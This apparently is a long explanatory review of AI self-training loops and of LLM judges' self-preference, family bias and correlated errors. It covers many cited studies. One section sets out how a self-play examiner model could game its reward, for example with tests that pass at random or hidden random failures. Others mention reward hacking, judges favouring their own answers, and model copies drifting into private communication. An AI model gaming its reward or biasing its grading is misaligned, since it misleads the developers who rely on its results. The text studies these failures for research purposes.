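The scores after training nearly agree, but the scores before training differ by up to 18.6 points. The untrained model can score 75.6 on MATH-500 under one test procedure, so it must already have had most of the ability that R-Zero seems to add under the others. Much of the larger gains probably comes from learning to present answers in the format the test requires. Under the procedure that gives the untrained model its highest score, R-Zero adds 2.2 points on MATH-500, or 11 problems.

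### What a model can learn from itself

A model can improve by filtering its own answers only if it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. *Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2024) studies the improvement a model gets when its own assessments decide which of its answers count, and calls it the *generation-verification gap*.

Suppose a student answers correctly with probability *p*. As judge, it accepts a share *a* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones. Among the accepted answers, the share of right ones exceeds *p* by

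$$\text{gap} = \frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

If *p* is 60%, *a* is 80% and *b* is 30%, then 80% of the accepted answers are right, so the gap is 20 percentage points. If the model accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero, however many answers it generates and filters. If it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, the gap is negative.

The formula also shows a gap in the difficulty reward, which measures *p*(1 − *p*), the room for improvement, but not *a* − *b*, the ability to tell right from wrong. For the question about Monday and Friday, *a* − *b* is zero because neither answer is better.

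Self-training can stall once the student mostly produces answers that its judge would accept, because filtering them again changes little. Further progress then requires a better judge or new kinds of questions.

A majority vote is a simple judge that prefers whatever the model says most often. Training on such a signal is called *sharpening*, because it concentrates probability on answers that the model already favours. The clearest example is the stripped-down form of self-rewarding where the reward is the logarithm of the model's own probability for an answer. If training also penalises departures from the current model, with a strength *β*, the best possible new model is

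$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

With *β* = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them so they add up to 1. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the student gives the right one 60% of the time. After one, two and three rounds, it gives the right answer 69%, 84% and 96% of the time. If it starts at 40%, the figures fall to 31%, 16% and 4%. Sharpening therefore helps only when the right answer is already the most likely one.

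### A slowly averaged teacher

Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, show how much a model can gain this way without outside answers. The developer supplies only a list of topics, such as "Abstract Algebra". Each round then has four steps:

1. The model writes a question on a topic, with a worked solution and an answer.
2. It solves the question again without seeing that solution, then solves a reworded version. The question survives only if all three answers agree. The program also discards questions that the student already answers the same way on every attempt.
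3. The student answers each remaining question and trains by self-distillation, matching the next-word probabilities of a teacher. The teacher is another copy of the model that can read the worked solution.
4. After each update, the teacher's weights move 5% of the way towards the student's, so the teacher is roughly an average of the student over the last 20 updates.

The second step partly protects against ambiguous questions, since rewording a question may change which meaning the model picks. It won't catch a question that the model misreads the same way every time.

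The fourth step made a large difference. With it, Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, improved its accuracy on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU from 37.5% to 47.7% in seven rounds. When the teacher instead copied the student's latest weights after every update, accuracy reached only 38.1%. Sick and colleagues explain that, without averaging, one bad batch immediately changes the targets for the next, so errors can reinforce themselves. Even with averaging, accuracy was lower after more rounds, at 46.2% after both 12 and 20.

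The MMLU result also looks like sharpening. The 37.5% is the model's accuracy when it has to choose an answer immediately. When it could reason first, the same untrained model scored 69.9%, and self-training raised this only to 71.1%. Much of the 10-point gain may therefore come from knowledge the model could already reach by reasoning. The method brought a larger gain on GSM8K with reasoning allowed, from 72.7% to 80.9%.

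Sick and colleagues also switched off the filters and replaced three-quarters of the answers in the worked examples with incorrect ones. The student still scored 40.8% on MMLU, above its starting point, while a student that learned by imitating the same material fell to 33.1%. The teacher uses the supplied answer as a hint, and an implausible one can have little effect on its output. In another experiment, a student whose teacher received no hint scored a similar 40.6%.

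That test used errors the researchers had inserted. A mistake the model makes consistently would look plausible to the teacher and pass the agreement checks. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that such errors enter the training data and that their method can only amplify what a model already knows.

The method also depends, less obviously, on outside information from the benchmarks. Its topics cover the same subjects as the benchmarks and, where possible, use the benchmarks' category names. The benchmark scores were also needed to decide when to stop, because only they showed that the model got worse after seven rounds. Sick and colleagues list a stopping rule that needs no labelled data as future work.

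### Model collapse

Self-training can also make a model's output less varied. Suppose a model trains from scratch in every round on 285 questions that the previous version wrote, and 1% of those questions are about leap years. Even if the model reproduces the proportions of its training data perfectly, the next set has a 6% chance of containing no leap-year questions. If that happens, no later version can bring the topic back. Over many rounds, rare material disappears first and the output becomes increasingly uniform, which is called *model collapse*.

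The usual reply is that developers can keep the real data and add each generated batch to it, so the leap-year questions remain in every training set. This assumes that they still have the original data and that generated text doesn't make up too much of the mix. Keeping old questions also preserves only the variety of the data and doesn't correct wrong answers to new ones.

The loops described here differ from that simple case because they continue training the existing weights instead of starting again. A model that stops writing about leap years may still be able to answer questions about them. But R-Zero's questions narrowed in its first 50 steps, which shows that an examiner can lose variety long before the student loses any knowledge.

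### When a program supplies the answer

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes coding tasks and solves them, and running the code provides the correct answers. The reward for proposing a task is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the fraction of attempts that succeed, except that it is zero if every attempt fails. The reward is therefore highest for tasks the model solves only occasionally.

A reliable answer key does not guarantee broad learning. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, Absolute Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base to 46.9, slightly less than the 48.2 R-Zero achieved with majority votes. The benchmarks covered mathematics and general reasoning, but Absolute Zero trained only on code. To illustrate this limit, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, imagine a person who can interact only with a Python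 interpreter. That person might master every detail of Python but would never learn what real software projects contain.

Wei and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, therefore ran self-play inside real projects. They used a version of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter programming model, from before its main reinforcement learning. As examiner, the model explores a project, works out how to run its tests and introduces a bug, usually by removing code or undoing an earlier change. It also removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. As student, it is given the missing tests as a specification and has to repair the code.

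A program checks each bug before the student receives it. The chosen tests must pass on the original code, and some must fail once the bug is in place. The program also restores the altered files one at a time to confirm that each contributes to the bug. When the student submits a repair, the program restores the original test files so the student can't pass by editing them. A failed repair can become a new, more complicated bug for another attempt.

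After 150 training steps, the model improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It stayed ahead of a version trained on issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is about five times the typical standard error that Wei and colleagues give for comparisons on that benchmark. Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, and the model never saw such descriptions during self-play, so it had learned more than the format of its own exercises.

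This loop doesn't need a stronger teacher, but it still depends on human work. Programmers wrote the original code, which shows that each bug has a solution, and they wrote the tests used to check whether a repair succeeds. The method also needs many such projects, already set up to run.

### How an examiner can win without teaching

Wei and colleagues nevertheless argue that an examiner that became good enough at this game would stop teaching the student anything. In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a stronger opponent forces a player to improve. But the examiner in a self-play loop is rewarded when the student solves a particular share of its problems, whether or not the student learns.

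For a valid bug, their examiner receives 1 − (1 + *α*)*s* if the student solves it on some attempts but not all, and −*α* otherwise, with *α* = 0.8. An invalid bug costs it −1. Averaging over *G* attempts gives the expected reward for a valid bug with a true solve rate of *p*:

$$R(p) = 1-(1+\alpha)\left[p+(1-p)^G\right].$$

This is highest where (1 − *p*)<sup>*G*−1</sup> = 1/*G*. With eight attempts, the best solve rate is about 26%, whatever the value of *α*, and an examiner that can hold it there has nothing more to gain. Wei and colleagues put the best rate at around 20%.

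The most direct way to do so is to write a test that passes at random 26% of the time. If the developer required tests to give the same result whenever they run on the same code, the examiner could generate the random number from the text of the student's code. A given repair would then always get the same result, but chance would still determine which repairs pass. If the developer stopped the examiner from writing tests, the examiner could hide a random failure in the program itself and make the code too confusing for the student to find it. In each case, the student can do nothing to improve its score.

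An examiner with less freedom can become what Wei and colleagues call a "tunnel-vision challenger". It finds one way to make problems harder, such as lengthening the numbers in a multiplication problem, and keeps doing it. It could also chain questions together and require the student to solve them all. If the student solves each question 80% of the time, it solves a chain of six 26% of the time. When the student improves to 90%, a chain of 13 brings the solve rate back to 25%. Either way, the student keeps practicing only one thing.

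These arguments concern an ideal examiner, and Wei and colleagues do not report that theirs discovered such tricks. They note that even a very capable model might not find them if it didn't understand its own situation. But milder forms of the problem do occur, such as R-Zero's wordy questions. When Wei and colleagues told their examiner to introduce bugs without suggesting how, it tended to make trivial one-line changes.

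They propose three remedies:

- Base the questions on large and varied collections of real material, such as code or documents.
- Limit self-play so that the examiner stays close to its original instructions and never gets as far as the tunnel-vision strategy.
- Do not use self-play to improve ordinary language without continued exposure to human writing, because two copies of a model could drift into a private way of communicating.

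One of their experiments suggests a fourth. When they rewarded the examiner only for producing valid bugs, and not for difficulty, the student did almost as well. They suspect that a solve rate from eight attempts is too noisy for the examiner to learn much from. A developer might therefore remove the incentive to manipulate the solve rate with little loss in the student's performance, at least in programming.

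That may not hold elsewhere. When Yu and colleagues left the examiner untrained in their own method, the student's average score in mathematics fell from 71.0 to 68.0. But the two experiments aren't equivalent, because Wei and colleagues' examiner still learned to write valid bugs and shared its weights with a student that was improving.

### Adding human examples or documents

Yu and colleagues' method, R-Few, adds a small amount of human data to R-Zero. The data come from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. Each time the examiner writes a question, it gets zero to five of these as examples. The student trains on human and generated questions that it solves 30% to 70% of the time. R-Few's questions stayed stable in length and variety, and its scores levelled off later than R-Zero's.

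In SPICE, a 2025 system by Liu, Jin and colleagues, the examiner instead writes its questions from a document that the student can't see, so the two can have the same weights. The table gives the average scores on the nine benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' comparison. They took the figures for Absolute Zero and SPICE from the SPICE paper, so small differences may come from how the models were tested.

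| Training | Help from outside the model | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Code execution | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | Large collection of documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | All 232,000 examples, without self-play | 54.3 | 56.0 |

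Human examples and documents both improved on R-Zero, by between 1.4 and 3.2 points. With self-play and 5% of the human data, the larger student did about as well as it did with all the human data and no self-play, but the smaller student was still 3.6 points behind on the same comparison. The comparison doesn't include a student trained only on the same 11,600 examples. R-Few gives those examples to the student as well as the examiner, so some of its advantage may come from ordinary training on good data.

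Li and colleagues' WIST gets its documents from the open web, so a developer only has to name a subject. The model divides the subject into topics and subtopics, and a program searches for web pages about the narrowest ones. The examiner and student then work as in SPICE. As a form of diagnosis, WIST counts a question as useful if the student answers it correctly in three, four or five of eight attempts, and it returns more often to topics that have recently produced useful questions.

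On 11 benchmarks, WIST raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 33.3 to 43.1, compared with 40.6 for R-Zero and 41.8 for SPICE. WIST also scored highest with two of the other three models, but with the smallest, which has three billion parameters, it scored 24.5 and SPICE 25.2. Li and colleagues suspect that small models handle the noise in web pages less well. Most of these margins are around one point, much less than the same untrained model's score varies between test procedures.

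The results in other subjects are more informative, because they show whether documents can improve a model at more than mathematics. When Li and colleagues switched to medicine, average accuracy on three medical benchmarks rose by 1.8 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 14.8 for the 8-billion one and 10.0 for the 14-billion one. The smallest model's score on a physics benchmark rose from 4.7 to 10.0 out of 100. These gains depend on accurate web pages and a program that can reliably compare the student's answer with the key. Li and colleagues warn that such checks are hard to design for law and medicine, where several answers may be acceptable.

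### Training the judge as well

Code and documents can't determine which of two letters or stories is better, so a training loop for such tasks needs a judge. A fixed judge limits what the student can learn, so Chu and colleagues' J-Zero trains the judge together with the examiner and student. A judge trained on its own preferences would reinforce its own biases, so J-Zero instead trains it on two kinds of comparison in which how the answers were produced determines which one counts as better.

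In the first kind, the student and the examiner answer the same question. J-Zero labels the student's answer as better because only the student has trained to answer questions. In the second, the examiner breaks a task into parts, the student solves each part, and the examiner combines the results. J-Zero labels the combined answer as better than the student's direct attempt at the whole task.

Chu and colleagues checked these labels with Claude Opus 4.8, which had no part in the training. Claude agreed with 87.9% of the first kind at the start and about 66% later, as the questions became harder for both models. It agreed with only 21.1% of the second kind in the first round, so most of those labels were probably backwards. Breaking up a task helps only once the student can solve the parts. Agreement on the second kind passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%.

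J-Zero kept improving through all ten rounds of the experiment. The table shows scores for Qwen3-4B-Base and separates the effect of having a judge from the effect of training it.

| Training | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero with a trained judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The fixed judge accounts for 82% of the gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. With that judge, the student kept pace for about three rounds and then levelled off, so training the judge seems to matter mainly for sustaining progress.

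J-Zero's judge was Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing 8-billion-parameter model already trained to score answers, although Chu and colleagues describe J-Zero as working from "zero data". The judge was twice the size of this student and came from a different family, Meta's Llama. The result shows that a student can improve alongside a capable outside judge, but not that one model can fill all three roles. Chu and colleagues also used the benchmarks to decide when to stop, keeping the last version before either average fell. A developer without such benchmarks would not know which version to keep.

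## Does a judge go easy on models related to it?

A judge is often related to the model it scores, as in self-rewarding training and Bloom's tests of Claude models, though J-Zero's judge came from a different model family than its student. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than they deserve. *Family bias* is the same tendency towards the outputs of other models in its family.

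Some judges favour their own work, by up to about 20 percentage points in the studies below. Others show no such bias, or judge their own work more harshly than that of other models. Researchers disagree about how common the bias is, largely because it is easy to confuse with ordinary errors of judgment.

### Separating bias from other causes

A judge can appear to favor its own answers without being biased toward them. If it compares pairs of answers and picks its own 70% of the time, its answers may be better. If it scores its own answers higher than human graders would, it may be lenient toward all models. If it could not solve a problem itself, it may be unable to tell which answer is right. It will then often pick its own wrong answer, but it would pick another model's wrong answer just as often.

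Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a ratio that deals with the first two of these causes. Let *O*(*J*, *G*) be the share of criteria that model *G*'s answers fail but judge *J* wrongly marks as met. Then

$$\text{self-preference ratio}(J) = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over unrelated models } G}.$$

If a judge wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of other models' failures, the ratio is 12/8, or 1.5. Only failed criteria count, so good answers can't raise the ratio. A judge that is lenient with all models raises both rates. To measure family bias, Pombal and colleagues replace the first rate with the average rate at which the judge wrongly passes its relatives' failures, excluding the judge itself.

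They tested 12 models from five developers, each as both judge and writer. The criteria came from three benchmarks. IFEval's criteria are instructions that a program can check, LiveCodeBench's are tests that the code written for a programming problem should pass, and HealthBench's were written by people for answers to medical questions. HealthBench has no objective answer key, so the researchers used a majority vote of five judges. The table gives the ratios for six of the models, with an asterisk where the 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

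| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15* | 1.54* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97* | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78* | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34* | 0.71* |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08* | 1.03 | 1.10* |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30* | 0.83 | 1.12* |

Clear criteria evidently don't prevent self-preference, since the largest ratios come from programming tests with only one right verdict. The same judge can favour itself on one benchmark and not on another, so a developer can't measure the bias once and apply that figure to every benchmark.

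GPT-5's ratio of 20 is partly due to its accuracy, as 97% of its LiveCodeBench verdicts were correct. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own has a ratio of 20. One that wrongly passes 40% and 60% has a ratio of 1.5, though the difference is about 20 percentage points in both cases.

The ratio could also reflect uncertainty, because a strong programmer fails mostly on hard problems, where any judge is more likely to miss the fault. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. Among the hardest, GPT-5's ratio was still 13.7, but GPT-OSS-120B's fell to 1.1. Difficulty may thus explain much of the apparent bias in GPT-OSS-120B, though not in GPT-5. Even GPT-5's ratio may not show favouritism, since GPT-5 could misread a problem that other models understand, write the wrong program, and later approve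 it for the same reason.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the panel's majority vote did, after correction for its general leniency. For Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Gemma model, the figure was 10.9. These figures measure favouritism only if the majority vote was right, and GPT-5 may sometimes have recognised a good answer that the panel marked down.

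### What happens when the judge is unsure

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for the judge's uncertainty on each question. They take questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer anyway. They then replace that answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and record the probability that the judge votes for the replacement. Because the question is equally hard for the judge both times, the difference between the two probabilities measures its self-preference.

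For example, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers on MATH-500 with an average probability of 54%, and for other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 34%, a self-preference of 20 points. Llama-3.2-3B showed no self-preference, voting for its own wrong answers 31% of the time and for other models' about 36% of the time.

The next table averages the results for 11 judges on three benchmarks with objective answers. MBPP+ consists of short programming tasks.

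| Benchmark | Vote for own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers | Judges with a significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 39.4% | 2.0 points | 2 of 11 |
| MBPP+ | 32.7% | 4.4 points | 7 of 11 |
| MMLU | 49.1% | 6.9 points | 7 of 11 |

Roytburg and colleagues report that the control reduces self-preference on MATH-500 by an average of 98.8%, whereas an audit that used only the first column of figures would find serious bias everywhere. The average understates the bias that remains in some judges, because a judge that ends up preferring other models' errors counts as a reduction of more than 100% and offsets one that still prefers its own, such as Qwen2.5-72B. The samples are also small for strong models, which make few mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B's result on MATH-500 is based on 20 questions.

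MMLU questions are multiple choice, so agreement about the answer could explain the remaining bias. A judge that chose option B may vote for B again because it still believes B is correct, whoever wrote the answer. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise. The researchers suspect that the judges respond to a style of argument learned in training.

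The bias on MMLU also grew with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, it rose with each larger model, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 for the 72-billion one. Developers tend to choose large models as judges because they are more accurate, but these results are a reason to measure a strong judge's bias rather than assume that ability removes it. Asking judges to reason before voting reduced the bias of some models but often increased it in the Qwen models.

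Across the study's nine datasets, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On two sets of news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred other models' inferior summaries to their own by 18 to 23 points. But GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so those results also depend on its judgment.

### A shared taste for model-written text

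Open-ended questions have no answer key, so a study of bias needs some other measure of quality. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues at Amazon (2025) used human ratings. They collected answers from nine models to 596 prompts and had three trained annotators rate each answer for qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. The same nine models then judged all the answers.

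A regression estimated how lenient each judge was and how closely its scores followed the human ones, then measured any extra credit the judge gave to its own answers or those of related models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave extra credit to both their own answers and those of related models. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

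The regression has no term for how highly models in general rate a particular writer. If every judge rated GPT-4o's prose higher than the human annotators did, the regression would count GPT-4o's own higher ratings as self-preference, even though the other judges shared that preference.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) separates the two by reanalysing a 2025 experiment. Five models chose between descriptions of products, research papers and films written by humans and ones written by the same five models. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

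Żatuchin's measure adjusts for how attractive each writer's text was to all the models and how much each model favoured model-written text in general, leaving any extra preference a model had for its own text. Averaged over the three kinds of description, this preference was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a true effect of five points, but it could easily have missed an effect of two or three points.

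The five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for newer ones. Żatuchin also declares a business interest, because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. But the data are public and came from another team.

His result doesn't contradict the findings on MMLU, because choosing between a human's and a model's description of a blender is a different task from deciding whether an answer is correct. In another experiment that he reanalysed, models favoured background passages they had written themselves by about 15 points. Those passages repeated what the model already believed, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of authorship.

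### Relatives and pupils

Family bias can affect more evaluations than self-preference, because a developer can easily avoid using the same model as judge and student but may still choose both from one family. Żatuchin cites two recent studies that tested for it directly. One covered four families of open models and found that judges gave models from their own family an extra 3.4 to 8.4 points. The other used clinical questions, with doctors' ratings for comparison, and found an extra 6.6 points within the GPT family and 11.5 within Gemma. Żatuchin's own data showed no family bias, but they included only one pair of related models.

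A judge can also be related to a student through training data. The 2025 paper *Preference Leakage* gave this its name and found that judges favour models trained on data generated by the judge or a related model. The student has picked up some of the judge's habits of writing and reasoning, so its answers may look better to that judge than to others.

In a closed loop, the judge is related to the student whenever the same model writes the student's training answers and later grades the student, as GPT-4 did in AutoDetect. Some of the drop in role-playing failures could therefore come from GPT-4 grading answers more leniently when they sound like its own. This can't explain the gains on IFEval, because a program grades that benchmark.

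Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied more recent judges in *CAREBench*, a test of how models respond to risks to children. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 graded answers from five models, including themselves. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each answering model's overall failure rate, the researchers found that the odds of a judge failing an answer were about 30% lower if the answer was its own. For example, if an unrelated judge would fail 30% of a model's answers, the model itself would fail about 23%.

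The analysis covers 7,489 decisions, which makes the effect look more certain than it is, because they come from only 15 pairings of judge and writer. A model judged itself in just three of those pairings. When Żatuchin analysed his own data choice by choice, the extra preference for a model's own text looked highly significant, but the differences between pairings were large enough to have produced it by chance.

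An effect of that size would matter for close comparisons but not for the largest differences in Bloom's results, which Claude Opus 4.1 judged. If Opus 4.1 had been equally lenient toward Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini's failure rate on delusional sycophancy would have fallen only from 88% to about 84%, still far above Claude Opus 4.5's rate of zero. Opus 4.1 also gave itself a high failure rate on self-preservation, which suggests that it doesn't strongly favor itself.

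### Do judges from other families solve the problem?

The usual remedy is a panel of judges from several developers. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different families. The panel was less biased than its individual members and at least as accurate, but some self-preference remained, with each model still voting on its own answers.

A stricter rule excludes every judge related to the model under test. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) tested this rule in a system where language models write a test, answer it and grade one another. Each panel had one judge each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Excluding the related judge left every ranking the same and changed each model's score by at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. Apartsin and Aperstein take this as evidence that a panel of judges from different vendors already neutralises judges' bias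 towards related models.

The result is weaker than it sounds. The comparison had only three candidates: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.2-3B. Meta had no judge on the panel, so Llama's score could not change. Llama trailed the nearest OpenAI model by at least 0.03 on every test, too far for a shift of 0.016 to move it up. The same judge was removed for both OpenAI models, so their order could change only if that judge had treated them differently. On one set of questions with objective answers, the three judges agreed on every item, so removing any of them could not change the scores.

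Averaging also makes one judge's bias look smaller. If one of three judges overrates a model by *b* and the others are accurate, the panel overrates it by *b*/3. A change of 0.016 after excluding that judge is therefore consistent with a bias of 0.048, or nearly five points out of 100. GPT-5 favoured itself by about as much on HealthBench.

The experiment shows that one related judge on a mixed panel need not distort a ranking of models that differ clearly in ability. It is less informative about a training loop, where developers often need to know whether a student has improved by two or three points since the last round. It also can't show what would happen if the related model were the only judge, as in self-rewarding training.

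Excluding related judges can make the grades less accurate. In CAREBench, the combination of judges that best matched human verdicts gave Claude Opus 4.6 70% of the weight, although Claude models were among those being graded. Giving the three judges equal weight matched human verdicts less often. Pombal and colleagues found that the quality of the judges reduced a panel's bias more than the variety of model families did. If the best available judge is related to the student, a developer may do better to keep it and measure its bias against a sample of human grades than to replace it with a weak unrelated judge.

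A panel can't remove a bias that its members share. Apartsin and Aperstein showed this by adding broken judges to a panel of four good ones and giving more weight to judges that agreed with the rest. Six judges that scored at random did almost no harm, because they didn't agree with anyone. But five judges with the same systematic error outnumbered the four good ones and reversed the ranking. Judges from different vendors can also share a bias, although Apartsin and Aperstein expect their errors to differ. In Żatuchin's data, models from four vendors all favored GPT-4's descriptions far more than people did.

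### Why a small bias matters more in a loop

A judge's two-point bias shifts a score in a ranking by only two points, but the same bias can greatly change a student's behaviour in training, because the student learns to produce whatever gets the extra points.

Suppose the student can answer a prompt in two styles. Style A sounds more like the judge, which gives it a bonus of *b*, but it is truly worse than style B by *d*. If each round of training raises the expected score while penalising departures from the current model with strength *β*, as in the earlier example of sharpening, the odds of style A after *n* rounds are

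$$\frac{\pi_n(A)}{\pi_n(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\; e^{\,n(b-d)/\beta}.$$

For example, the judge might give a bonus of 0.02 to a style that is actually worse by 0.01, with *β* = 0.05. A student that starts by using each style half the time would then use the worse one 55% of the time after one round, 73% after five and 88% after ten, even though the judge's bias stays the same. A larger *β* would slow the change, but training favors the worse style whenever the bonus exceeds the real difference in quality.

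A judge's bias is harmful when it favours some of the student's answers over others, for example because they have a more familiar style. Reinforcement learning and preference optimization usually compare several answers from the same student, so if a judge added two points to everything its own model wrote, the bonus would not affect training. It would also cancel out when the developer compared the student's scores before and after training.

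In a training loop, the shared taste that Żatuchin describes may be more dangerous than a judge's strict preference for its own work, because a judge from another developer could still reward the student for sounding more like a language model and less like a person. Preference leakage is also a risk in a loop, because a student can become more like its judge with every batch of answers it copies, and its gains may then show up only in that judge's scores.

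It is still uncertain whether this happens at a significant scale. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking and make training level off or deteriorate sooner, but they leave testing this to future work. The other five papers discussed in detail here also measured the bias of fixed judges on fixed sets of answers. None trained a student on a biased judge's grades over several rounds and measured the bias after each round.

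The closest evidence that Pombal and colleagues cite is *Pride and Prejudice*, a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues. It found that a model's bias towards its own answers grows when the model repeatedly criticises and revises them. That process doesn't change the model's weights, so the paper shows the bias growing over successive drafts, not over rounds of training.

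## Which mistakes stay invisible when examiner and student share an origin?

A closed loop can miss some mistakes even when the judge isn't biased towards related models. The judge may have learned the same falsehoods as the student, or the examiner may never test for a particular weakness. The examiner may also pass its own traits to the student through the training data it writes, and then not test for them.

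### Shared errors in a yes/no test

Suppose a student answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 200 wrong. The judge has no answer key, so it answers each question itself and marks the student wrong whenever they disagree. The judge gets 150 of the questions wrong. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so when both get a question wrong, they agree and the judge marks the student's answer correct.

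If the two models' errors are independent, the judge is wrong on 15% of the student's 200 mistakes, so it misses 30 and catches 170. The table compares this judge with a related one that shares 120 errors with the student.

| | Independent errors | 120 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Student's mistakes that the judge catches | 170 | 80 |
| Student's mistakes that the judge passes | 30 | 120 |
| Right answers that the judge marks wrong | 120 | 30 |
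| Apparent failure rate | 29% | 11% |

A developer who checks only the related judge's failed items by hand won't see the 120 mistakes it missed. The related judge may even look better than the independent one, because 73% of the items it marked as failed are real mistakes, compared with 59% for the independent judge.

Now suppose the developer trains the student until it agrees with the judge on every question. In both cases the student ends up with the judge's 150 errors, and the loop reports no failures. Training has lowered the true error rate from 20% to 15%, but the loop's results don't show the remaining errors.

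An independent judge is more useful if the developer consults an outside source about each disagreement. If that source settles every disagreement correctly and the student learns the results, 30 mistakes remain with the independent judge, compared with 120 with the related one.

A common measure of the overlap is the correlation between two models' errors. If the models have error rates *p* and *q* and are both wrong on a share *c* of the items, the correlation is

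$$\rho = \frac{c-pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}.$$

It is 0 for independent errors and 0.63 for the related judge in the example.

### How often real models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, where questions had more options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

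Shared origin explained only a little of this agreement on wrong answers. With accuracy held constant, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 2.2 percentage points more often on Helm and 6.6 points more often on Hugging Face. A shared base architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard with that information. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

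Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same errors. They underrated more accurate models, whose right answers they sometimes marked wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA, which adjusts for accuracy and takes account of how confident each model is. It compares the agreement between two models, *c*<sub>obs</sub>, with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, *c*<sub>exp</sub>:

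$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

For example, suppose two fully confident models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent and spread their wrong answers evenly across the incorrect options, they would agree on about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is 0.28.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they don't think difficulty explains the trend.

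Test writers often include a wrong option meant to attract people who misunderstand the question, but both papers treat all wrong options as equally tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this. For each pair among 38 models, it uses the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match anyway. Some excess agreement remained across ten benchmarks. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum), it averaged 0.167 for pairs whose writing had the most similar patterns and 0.086 for pairs whose writing differed most.

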